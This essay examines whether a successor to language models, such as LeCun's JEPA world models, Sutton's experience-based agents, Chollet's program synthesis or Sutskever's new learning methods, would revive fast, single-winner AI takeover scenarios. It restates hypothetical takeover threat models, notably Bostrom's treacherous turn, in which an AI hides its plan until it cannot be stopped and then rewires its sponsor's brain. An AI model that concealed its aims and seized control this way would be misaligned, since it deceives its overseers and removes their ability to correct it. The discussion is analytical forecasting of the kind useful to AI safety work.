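# Whether a new AI paradigm after language models would bring back fast, unipolar takeover scenarios with alien goals

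## The old takeover scenario and why language models weakened it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence, or a few people in command of one, gains control of the world. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual tasks could design a still better machine, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task. That machine could design a better one again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In the 2000s and early 2010s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, developed this idea into a fairly specific scenario. One small project builds an AI that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent (much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work)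 within days, weeks or months. No rival catches up, and the AI pursues goals in which human welfare plays no part.

Language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its competitors, came later. They first learn to predict text and then go through further training. Their history so far looks little like the scenario, and most people who work on AI safety have dropped it. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who still holds to much of it, wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that his colleagues now consider it somewhere between extremely unlikely and already refuted. Byrnes thinks they are judging by the wrong technology. If a different kind of AI replaces language models, the reasons for dropping the scenario might no longer apply.

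### The three parts of the scenario

Takeoff is the passage from AI of limited importance to AI far beyond human ability, and a fast takeoff lasts months or less. Bostrom drew the line more tightly in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), where "fast" meant minutes to days and a takeoff of months or years was "moderate". He thought both likelier than a slow one. The core of his reasoning, as summarised in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, is one equation:

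rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a team of fixed size supplies the effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence rises at a constant rate. At the point Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself starts to supply most of the effort. Effort then grows with intelligence, so intelligence rises exponentially, or even faster if recalcitrance also falls. Bostrom thought recalcitrance could fall if, for example, researchers found one last missing insight, bought far more hardware, or let the machine read the whole internet.

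Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. His example was the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. The Chicago reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. That pace was manageable because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. Without that delay, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. Someone who had only the graph of past output could not have told the two cases apart.

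Yudkowsky's evidence came mainly from human evolution, not from the reactor. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so he inferred that better minds do not get exponentially harder to build. This is only indirect evidence about AI, because it comes from a single lineage shaped by natural selection rather than by engineers.

The second part of the scenario is a single winner. A world is unipolar if one AI system or group ends up far ahead of all others, and multipolar if several stay comparable. The scenario depends on whether the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals if it chooses to. As Katja Grace (2014) explained in *Superintelligence 7*, Bostrom expected a faster takeoff to widen the gap between the leader and the next project. For example, if two projects follow the same exponential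 curve seven days apart, the leader is about 1 per cent ahead when capability doubles every year, but 128 (2⁷) times as capable when it doubles every day.

The remaining part of the scenario concerns the AI's goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very capable system need not share any human goals. Yudkowsky added that human values are too complex to state in a short instruction, and that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire matter and energy. His standard example is a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible, which can use people's atoms even though it isn't hostile to them. Bostrom's own example, in the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, is an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it gives helpful answers and earns money. Once it is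 clever enough, it puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, and if it foresees resistance, it hides the plan until nobody can stop it. Bostrom called this change in behaviour the treacherous turn.

The scenario depends on speed, which turns a small lead into a decisive one and leaves no time to notice and correct bad goals. The single winner's goals then determine the future. Neither speed nor concentration of power implies that those goals will be alien, and Yudkowsky said a fast takeoff could go well if the builders had got the goals right. He also did not think that competition among many AIs would keep people safe. AIs might sell improvements to one another, but nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain, so people would fall behind all of them.

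### The early objections

The scenario had critics long before ChatGPT. The economist Robin Hanson debated it with Yudkowsky on a shared blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it never came close to dominating anything. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and a small team cannot supply them alone.

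Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never changed the human brain, which did the inventing, whereas an AI could rewrite the process that improves it. He also expected AI projects to gain little from each other's progress, because AI designs in 2008 had so little in common that no project could directly use what another had learned. He thought hominids pulled ahead of chimpanzees for a similar reason, because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool.

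Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed to Grace's post, quantified the sceptics' case by estimating that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. The dispute was therefore about whether a jump of that size was realistic, and in 2014 neither side could point to an AI system that settled it.

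### What language models changed

Language models supplied some evidence, most of it favourable to the sceptics.

Language models made the speed of the old scenario less plausible. Developers found that a model's error in predicting text falls along a fairly smooth curve as they spend more computing power on training, with each tenfold increase cutting the error by roughly the same proportion. This let them forecast a large model's error from small ones. Moving along the curve also takes chips, buildings and electricity, which nobody can produce in a week. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, the engineer Jacob Cannell used this to argue against an overnight takeoff. He estimated that training a human-level system takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and that all the world's high-end AI chips together, then fewer than a million, could perform about 10²⁶ a day. If each step up in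 ability takes ten times more training, then at the upper estimate an AI that had seized every one of those chips would still need over a week for its first step. At the lower estimate, it might manage three steps in about the same time.

Language models made a fast takeoff look less likely but did not rule it out. Cannell's chip count is long out of date, and a larger stock of chips shortens every step. His bound also depends on his view that no vastly more efficient algorithm remains to be found. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the opposite possibility, that AI systems automate AI research and speed up progress by improving software on a fixed amount of hardware.

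Language models also used up one of the sources of sudden growth that Bostrom had imagined, in which an AI reaches human level and then reads the internet. A participant in the 2014 reading group wondered why such a system would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to becoming less stupid. Language models did roughly that, taking in a large part of the web while they were still far below human level, so the gain came early and gradually.

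So far, several rich companies have stayed within months of one another in developing language models. In 2008, Hanson listed conditions that keep competitors close, including information leaks, shared standards, and products whose quality depends on many small choices instead of a few crucial ones. The language-model industry meets these conditions well. The companies use variants of one network design, the transformer, train them on overlapping text, and hire each other's staff. Yudkowsky's expectation that AI projects would have incompatible designs fits this industry badly, though by 2013 he had already granted that Hanson's argument had changed his view somewhat.

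But a lead of months is reassuring only while progress is slow. A project three months ahead of its rival is about 19 per cent more capable if capability doubles every year, and about 8,000 times more capable if it doubles every week. Bostrom himself expected gaps of a few months to a few years between leading projects, based on historical cases. So the close race among today's companies makes a single winner less likely only if the case against a fast takeoff also holds.

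The change in how people thought about goals has to do with two ways of learning. In imitation learning, a system learns to produce what people produced in the same situation. Given the words "she put the kettle on to make a cup of", a language model learns to give "tea" a higher probability because that is what people wrote. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its own actions, without being shown the right ones. A program that plays Go against itself, for example, receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and becomes more likely to repeat moves that led to wins. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better than any human player this way without seeing any human games.

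The old examples of goals gone wrong mostly resembled reinforcement learning. In 2008, Yudkowsky criticised a proposal to train an AI to value happiness by rewarding it for pictures of smiling people; he expected the result to be a galaxy full of tiny molecular smiles. A language model, by contrast, has to learn the concepts people use in order to predict what they write about promises, jokes or cruelty, and it picks up their manners too. Cannell summarises this as "humans in produces humans out". A present-day model can readily explain why the sponsor would not want the electrodes.

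A machine can understand what people want without wanting it, and Yudkowsky's argument was always about what the machine wants. Developers also add reinforcement learning after the imitation stage, so text is no longer the only influence on how a model behaves. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares still expect people to lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

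### A conditional question

All of this evidence comes from one technology. The smooth curve describes how one kind of network improves with computing power, and other kinds have other curves. Byrnes points to a well-known 2020 study in which transformers and an older type of network followed different curves on the same task. The close race depends on a recipe that every leading company knows and on training runs that only rich companies can afford. The human concepts come from human text. A system that learned in another way might lack any of these features, and the corresponding reason for dropping the old scenario would then no longer apply. That would return the question roughly to where Hanson and Yudkowsky left it, without making the scenario true.

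It helps to keep two uncertainties apart. Let S stand for a shift to a new kind of AI, and R for the return of one part of the scenario, say a fast takeoff. Then

P(R) = P(R | S) × P(S) + P(R | no S) × P(no S)

Much of the public argument is about P(S), the chance that a shift happens at all. Byrnes traces his disagreement with most colleagues to this point, since they expect language models to reach superintelligence and he does not. But someone could think a shift unlikely and still agree with him about what would follow from one, or expect a shift next year and think it would change little. The conditional question is how far P(R | S) exceeds P(R | no S). P(R | no S) is not zero, because AI research done by language models might bring speed back without a shift. The answer can differ for speed, concentration and goals.

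The answer also depends on how large the shift is. The smallest candidate is a new training stage on the same models. Developers have already made one such change, when they took models trained on text and added reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Byrnes counts this as part of the same paradigm, along with training on images and adding extra software around models. The owners, the data centres and the training text all stay the same, although enough reinforcement learning might weaken some of what the models learned from the text.

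A larger change would be a hybrid that adds a new learning method to a language model. One example would be a model capable of continual learning, which keeps acquiring lasting knowledge and skills while in use. Such a system would still start with human concepts, and the companies with the best language models would have a head start in building it. Its rate of progress would be harder to predict, because it could improve without waiting for the next big training run.

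The largest change would be a system that starts without a language model. Byrnes expects a system of this sort, which he calls brain-like AGI. It would start from a random initial state and learn and plan by the same principles as the human brain. None of the three reasons for dropping the old scenario automatically applies to such a system. Some might still apply, since its builders could give it books to read or find that it needs enormous data centres after all. Evidence that language models lack something important does not by itself favour this outcome over a hybrid or another training stage.

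## What critics say language models lack, and what they would build instead

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Ilya Sutskever are the best-known critics who argue that language models will have to be replaced or deeply changed. LeCun and Sutton have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Sutskever led much of the research behind the GPT models. Each names a different defect and proposes a different fix. By late 2026 none had publicly shown a general system that could compete with the leading language models, so their case rests mostly on arguments and small demonstrations.

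### LeCun: predicting the world instead of text

LeCun, who built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s, worked at Meta for 12 years and told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) covers a talk he gave in Paris in July 2026. He granted that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but said they will not lead to real intelligence. Over the years he has given three reasons for this view, some better than others.

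One argument compares the data a child sees with the text used to train a language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the training text of a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. But most of the child's data is repetitive, since a wall looks much the same from one second to the next, and children born blind still learn to reason. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a learner can only predict a signal that has regularities. The byte count shows that video is a large and mostly unused source of data, but not that intelligence requires it.

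Another reason is about errors. Suppose each token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is then

P(right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of introducing a mistake, an answer has a 37 per cent chance of still being correct after 1,000 tokens and almost no chance after 10,000. But this calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent. Models that reason at length often correct their own mistakes, so the argument is weaker now than when it was first made.

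LeCun's best argument is that the way language models predict text does not work well for video. A language model chooses from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so it can give each one a probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a pen standing on its tip is about to fall, a network that must predict the pixels, and is penalized for every wrong one, scores best by drawing the average of all the possible falls, which is a blur. It also devotes computation to details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

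His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Training works as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the part of a video that the system can see, x, into a list of numbers called a representation.
2. A second encoder does the same for a hidden or later part, y.
3. A predictor takes the first representation and guesses the second.
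4. Training adjusts the networks to make the distance between Pred(Enc(x)) and Enc(y) small.

The system never has to draw y, so the encoders can leave out the leaves and keep the fact that the pen is falling. But they can also collapse, which means that both produce the same numbers for every input. The prediction is then always perfect, and the system has learned nothing. Researchers prevent this by adding a term to the training objective that forces the representations to vary. In *LeJEPA* (2025), Randall Balestriero and LeCun proved that, under their assumptions, the representations should follow a Gaussian distribution that spreads evenly in all directions. They used one such term to replace a collection of tricks for preventing collapse.

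A world model is a predictor that also takes an action as input, so it can predict the action's results. LeCun would use it for planning. The system starts from its representation of the present, s₀, imagines a series of actions, and computes each next state as sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ). A cost function scores each imagined state, with lower scores for better states. The system searches for the actions with the lowest total cost, carries out the first one, observes the world again and repeats. The builders fix part of the cost function, and another part is a trained estimate of costs further ahead. LeCun told Newsweek that a system of this kind can do nothing except accomplish the goals people give it.

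Meta tested the idea on robots in 2025, while LeCun was still there. Its researchers trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on under 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. They used it to control arms in two laboratories it had no data from, and gave it a picture of the desired result. The model chose actions to minimise the distance between the state it imagined and its representation of that picture. The arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in roughly 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps, and the model planned only a short way ahead.

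LeCun is now pursuing the approach at AMI Labs in Paris. According to Sacra's *AMI Labs*, the company announced a $1.03 billion seed round in March 2026 that valued it at about $4.5 billion, with investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures. LeCun is chairman, and the chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who previously ran the medical AI company Nabla. HackerNoon recounts that LeBrun saw the risks of using language models in patient care while at Nabla, because they can invent facts. Nabla is now one of AMI's partners.

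AMI has not yet produced much that outsiders can judge. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported on preprints from LeCun's circle in late May that gave theoretical support for the JEPA training target but found that current models remain brittle. In September, Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Investment in "world models" is a poor measure of support for LeCun's idea. World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, generates detailed three-dimensional scenes from a picture or a description, which is close to the approach LeCun rejects.

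### Sutton: learning from experience instead of people

LeCun would train AI on video instead of text. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to learning from any recordings, including video.

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton is less sure than many of his readers that this predicts success for language models. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) takes this remark as its starting point. If Sutton is right, systems that gather their own knowledge will eventually overtake language models, just as chess programs that relied on search overtook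 those full of grandmasters' rules.

Sutton argues that a language model learns what a person would say but never finds out from the world whether it was right. An animal predicts what will happen, sees what does happen, and changes, but a language model in use doesn't correct itself this way. In Sutton's view, it also has no goal outside the text, so nothing makes one action better than another. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top.

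Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project at Google DeepMind, proposed an alternative with four changes in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). An agent would have one stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of separate conversations. It would act on the world through sensors, software and machines as well as through text. Its rewards would come from measured results. It would be free to reason in ways that people do not. Most of their argument depends on the third change. Today a human rater may reward a model for a cake recipe that looks good on the page, so the model can never do better than the rater's judgement. If the reward depended on how the cake tasted, the model could discover good recipes that the rater would have marked down.

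Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then produced about 100 million more by trial and error, with a proof checker verifying which were valid. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this method because the checker gives immediate and error-free feedback. A system that gives health advice might have to wait years for evidence that its advice worked. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user's feedback could decide which measurements count as reward, such as heart rate or hours of sleep, and that the system could adjust the mix when the user is unhappy.

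Sutton's own design goes further. He presented it in August 2025 under the name OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option here is a learned way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking to the door. OaK starts with almost nothing built in and constructs its concepts in a loop. For a household robot, one turn of the loop might look like this:

1. From its raw sensations the agent constructs a new feature, say one that is active when a cup is in its hand.
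2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature active without giving up too much of its ordinary reward.
3. By practice it learns an option that achieves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with such models, so it can think in steps like "fetch the cup" instead of single motor commands.

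The agent keeps the features that are useful in planning and builds further features from them. All its parts learn continually, and it adjusts the learning speed of each connection in its networks separately.

Sutton acknowledges that no one yet knows how to make all of this work. One obstacle is that ordinary neural networks learn badly when they have to keep learning indefinitely. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), by Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues, tested a network on 2,000 image tasks in a row, each of which required it to tell two kinds of object apart. With standard methods, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the last, about what a far simpler linear model achieves. Continually resetting a small number of little-used units preserved the network's ability to learn. That addresses one obstacle, but the first step of the loop,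 inventing good features, remains largely unsolved, and OaK is still a plan rather than a working general agent. Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that pursues learning from experience.

Rogers objects that a system has to depend on people when the subject is human knowledge itself. A program can keep learning about the games in Sutton's examples by playing itself, but it cannot work out by practice when a treaty was signed or what a word means in Danish. A machine that began by learning from experience, as a squirrel does, would probably end up reading what people have written too. Unlike a language model, it would already have concepts and aims of its own when it started to read.

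### Chollet: efficient learning of new skills

Chollet, a former Google engineer who wrote the popular programming library Keras, thinks the field has been measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill says little about intelligence, because builders can buy skill with enough training data or enough built-in rules. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weightings and averages, his formula amounts to

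intelligence ≈ (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 50 million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. The difficulty of generalising measures how much the test differs from anything in training, so a system gets no credit for repeating what it has practised.

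Chollet's definition is clear, but people who care about what AI can do to the world may reasonably care more about how skilled a system becomes than about how much experience it needed to get there. A system that learned inefficiently from the entire internet could still be better than everyone at designing AI. Chollet answers that it would fail on problems unlike any in its training, and that science consists largely of such problems.

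To test for the ability, he designed the ARC puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles also illustrate what he would build. A rule might be "find the largest shape, colour it red, move it to the bottom", which is a program of three operations. A system that finds the program can apply it exactly to any grid, and three examples are usually enough to rule out nearly all the wrong programs. Finding a program that fits the examples is called program synthesis.

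The number of possible programs grows too quickly with length to try them all. With 100 basic operations, there are a million three-step programs, which a computer can try in moments, but 10²⁰ ten-step programs. Chollet would therefore use a neural network to guess which operations are worth trying. If it can narrow the choice to three plausible operations at each step, only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ten-step programs remain. He compares this to the way people combine intuition with deliberate reasoning. The full system would work like a programmer. Given a new task, it would assemble a program from a library of parts, test the result, and save any useful new part for later tasks, so it would improve as the library grew.

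In January 2025, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced Ndea, a company to build this. They described a research programme but no product, and most of the public evidence for the approach comes from puzzle-solvers that other people built, some of which were built on language models. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each ARC puzzle and kept those that reproduced the puzzle's examples. This method solved about half of a public test set. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on the puzzles that December, Chollet suggested that it was searching through something like programs, written as chains of thought in ordinary words.

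So language models may be able to acquire the part he says is missing. That part also suits some problems much better than others. A computer can check whether a program reproduces a grid, but it has no comparable way to check whether a letter will calm an angry customer, and most of what people do at work is more like writing the letter.

### Sutskever: generalising as well as people do

Sutskever is the critic with the strongest ties to language models, since he was chief scientist of OpenAI until 2024 and worked on the research that led to its reasoning models. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said that pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would end in its current form. Computing power keeps growing, he argued, but there is only one internet, and he compared its data to a fossil fuel. He also showed a graph of brain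 weight against body weight, in which most mammals lie along one line and early humans and their relatives lie along a steeper one. He took this as evidence that evolution had once produced a different way to scale, though the graph doesn't show what the AI equivalent would be.

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he divided the recent past into an age of research, from about 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He expected another age of research to follow. He said more computing power would still help, but a hundred times as much would not transform what the models can do.

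His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He described a coding assistant that can win programming contests, yet fixes one bug by creating a second, and when told about the second, brings back the first. He explained the contrast by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Language models are a more extreme version of the first student, because companies train them on large numbers of tasks chosen with the tests in mind.

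Sutskever argues that the human advantage over language models is a better way of learning and not only inherited knowledge. He accepts that people do not learn to see and move from scratch, because evolution has trained them for hundreds of millions of years. But our ancestors did no algebra and wrote no software, and people still learn both from relatively little practice. His argument is plausible, though algebra may draw on older abilities that evolution did have time to shape, such as handling objects and following rules.

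Sutskever would not describe his own method, but he hinted at one mechanism. In reinforcement learning on a long task, the system may get no reward until the end. A value function estimates along the way how well things are going, as a chess player knows that losing the queen is bad long before the game is lost. Sutskever suggested that emotions do this job in people, and mentioned a patient with brain damage who felt no emotions and took hours to choose a pair of socks. The product he had in mind would be very good at learning and would pick up jobs by doing them, more like a gifted teenager than a finished expert. He expected systems that learn as well as people to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

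He and two co-founders started his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), in June 2024 and promised that "product cycles" would not distract them, Fortune (2024) reported. Co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever became chief executive. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists the company's funding: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and an investment from Nvidia in July 2026. Nvidia did not disclose the amount, but Bloomberg reported $5 billion, according to Verdict. That would bring the total raised to about $8 billion, for a company with around 50 staff.

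The Nvidia deal gives SSI access to a new generation of chips and about ten times its previous computing power. In the announcement by NVIDIA (2026), Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Nvidia invested after getting what it called rare access to that research, which is some evidence that SSI has a result worth showing. But Nvidia also sells the chips, so it gains from the deal even if the research fails. Sutskever has said only that the research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions" (quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*).

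In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker, whose fund has a stake in SSI, said that the company would release its first model within weeks. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation that the model could update its own connections while reading, and so would remember what it read. SSI confirmed none of this. FutureSearch (2026) reported that SSI had released no model, product or paper as of 14 November, and put the chance of any release or public demonstration before the end of the year at 5 per cent.

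### How far the proposals agree

The four critics agree that language models lack something but disagree about what, and some of their proposed fixes contradict each other. Sutton puts reward at the centre of his approach, but LeCun has advised researchers to use reinforcement learning as little as possible and to plan with a world model instead. Chollet wants discrete programs, while LeCun wants systems to reason in continuous representations, without needing symbols. Chollet would also build in some basic human knowledge, such as objects and counting, a practice that Sutton's *Bitter Lesson* warns against.

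This disagreement weakens the argument from authority. The four experts all doubt language models, but that does not amount to support for any particular successor, and at least some of them must be wrong about what is essential. Several may also be partly right. Progress would then come from a series of additions by different groups, which looks less like the single missing insight that Bostrom imagined.

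The proposals also differ in how much of today's technology they would keep. The milder version of Silver and Sutton's programme would change the least, since developers would take an existing language model and train it further on measured results. AlphaProof followed that pattern by combining a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's learning method. Companies that already do reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would only have to extend it to slower and messier tasks.

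Chollet's proposal is best classed as a hybrid. His design does not require a language model, but it needs a network that can guess which programs are likely to work, and language models are the best at this so far. LeCun's approach also has a hybrid version. Meta's researchers connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model so that the combined system could answer questions about videos.

OaK and LeCun's full architecture are the largest changes, because in both the system would form its basic concepts from action or observation before it dealt with text. They come closest to the brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects, but are also furthest from matching the performance of language models. SSI could belong anywhere on this scale. Its interest in the brain might lead it to build a system from scratch, or equally to apply a learning rule from neuroscience to a language model.

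## Whether progress in language models has stalled

People who say that language models have reached a plateau may mean that each new model is hardly better than the last, or that the models will still lack a certain ability however much their results improve. The second claim can be true even when the first is false, as with chess programs, which have improved for decades and still cannot write a letter. For language models, the first claim is now false, but the second is still open and matters more for whether a different kind of AI will replace them.

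### Results since 2024

Talk of a plateau began in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Other outlets reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic, and Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a lukewarm reception, and GPT-5 disappointed many users that August.

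The reports were probably right that pre-training was giving smaller returns, but developers had other ways to improve their models. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: pre-training, reinforcement learning, more computation while a model answers, and the software that turns a model into an agent. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that all four had kept working so far and that his numerical forecasts had been too low.

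One of those numbers concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems commissioned by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch first tried such problems on several models in 2024, the best solved fewer than 2 per cent, Scientific American reported. The top score was 40.7 per cent by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, so models improved rapidly during most of the supposed plateau year. Todd had expected 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

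Companies can prepare their models for a benchmark, so new research results are better evidence of progress. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* mentioned that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. In October the company published solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of these results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do a great deal with them. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Between April and August, the share of new mathematics preprints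 that acknowledged help from AI rose from 4 to 25 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, and 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution.

The physicist Adam Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, called the October results an achievement but pointed out that people had supplied both the problems and the earlier work on them. This isn't evidence of a stall, since human mathematicians also start from other people's problems and papers. It is relevant to the second claim, because people also built the fields in which those problems arose, and nobody has yet seen language models do that on their own.

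Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to resist preparation by giving each one its own rule. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the yearly contest on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026. Contest entries have to run offline, and the winning 2025 entries described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) trained further during the test, so the jump is better evidence about specialised puzzle-solvers than about large commercial models.

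ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, is a better test of those models. It puts the player into small video games without explaining the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number people needed on their first try, and 100 per cent means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. In the middle of the year ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the test, still called the games hard for current AI. Within months that was out of date:

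| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The gap between the last two columns is a reason not to treat a low score as proof that a model lacks an ability. Much of what the models seemed to lack in the spring was a good way to remember what they had just worked out. In July, OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history instead of losing it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program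 against what had happened, and plan with it. This raised Claude models' scores to 99 per cent on the public games without changing their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A team at NVIDIA (2026) likewise raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent by building a better agent system around it.

### What Byrnes meant by a plateau

Byrnes used to predict that language models would plateau. In an interview in early 2026, he said "plateau" had never been the right word, because it implies that the models stop improving in every respect. He thinks they will keep getting better, as chess engines have, but will never match the human brain in some respects. He also admitted that, if forced to predict their progress in advance, he would have guessed too low.

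Byrnes attributes language models' successes to the amount of training data. Tens of thousands of Olympiad mathematics problems have been published with solutions, and only so many techniques can solve them, so a new problem can usually be solved by combining known techniques. Most software that people want also resembles software that already exists. Byrnes expects models to struggle when they have to build new ideas on other new ideas, none of which were in their training data.

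Aaronson (2026) complains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that sceptics respond to each new achievement by saying that nobody ever doubted it and naming a harder one. Byrnes's change of wording looks a little like this, though he was open about making it. But his corrected claim is harder to test than the old one, because almost any success can be attributed to similarity with something in the training data. The best way to make it more precise is to look at how much data the models need.

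### How much data people and models use

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) argues that the sample efficiency of models has hardly improved in recent years, and that models have got better mainly because companies trained them on more and better data.

His basic comparison is easy to check. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour for 15 hours a day takes in about 11 million words a year, or roughly 200 million by the age of 18. Patel puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ignoring the small difference between words and tokens, the ratio is

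10 trillion / 200 million = 50,000

100 trillion / 200 million = 500,000

Developers of several large open models have published figures of about 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which give ratios of 75,000 to 200,000. The ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion tokens, so Patel's "close to a million fold" is at the upper end.

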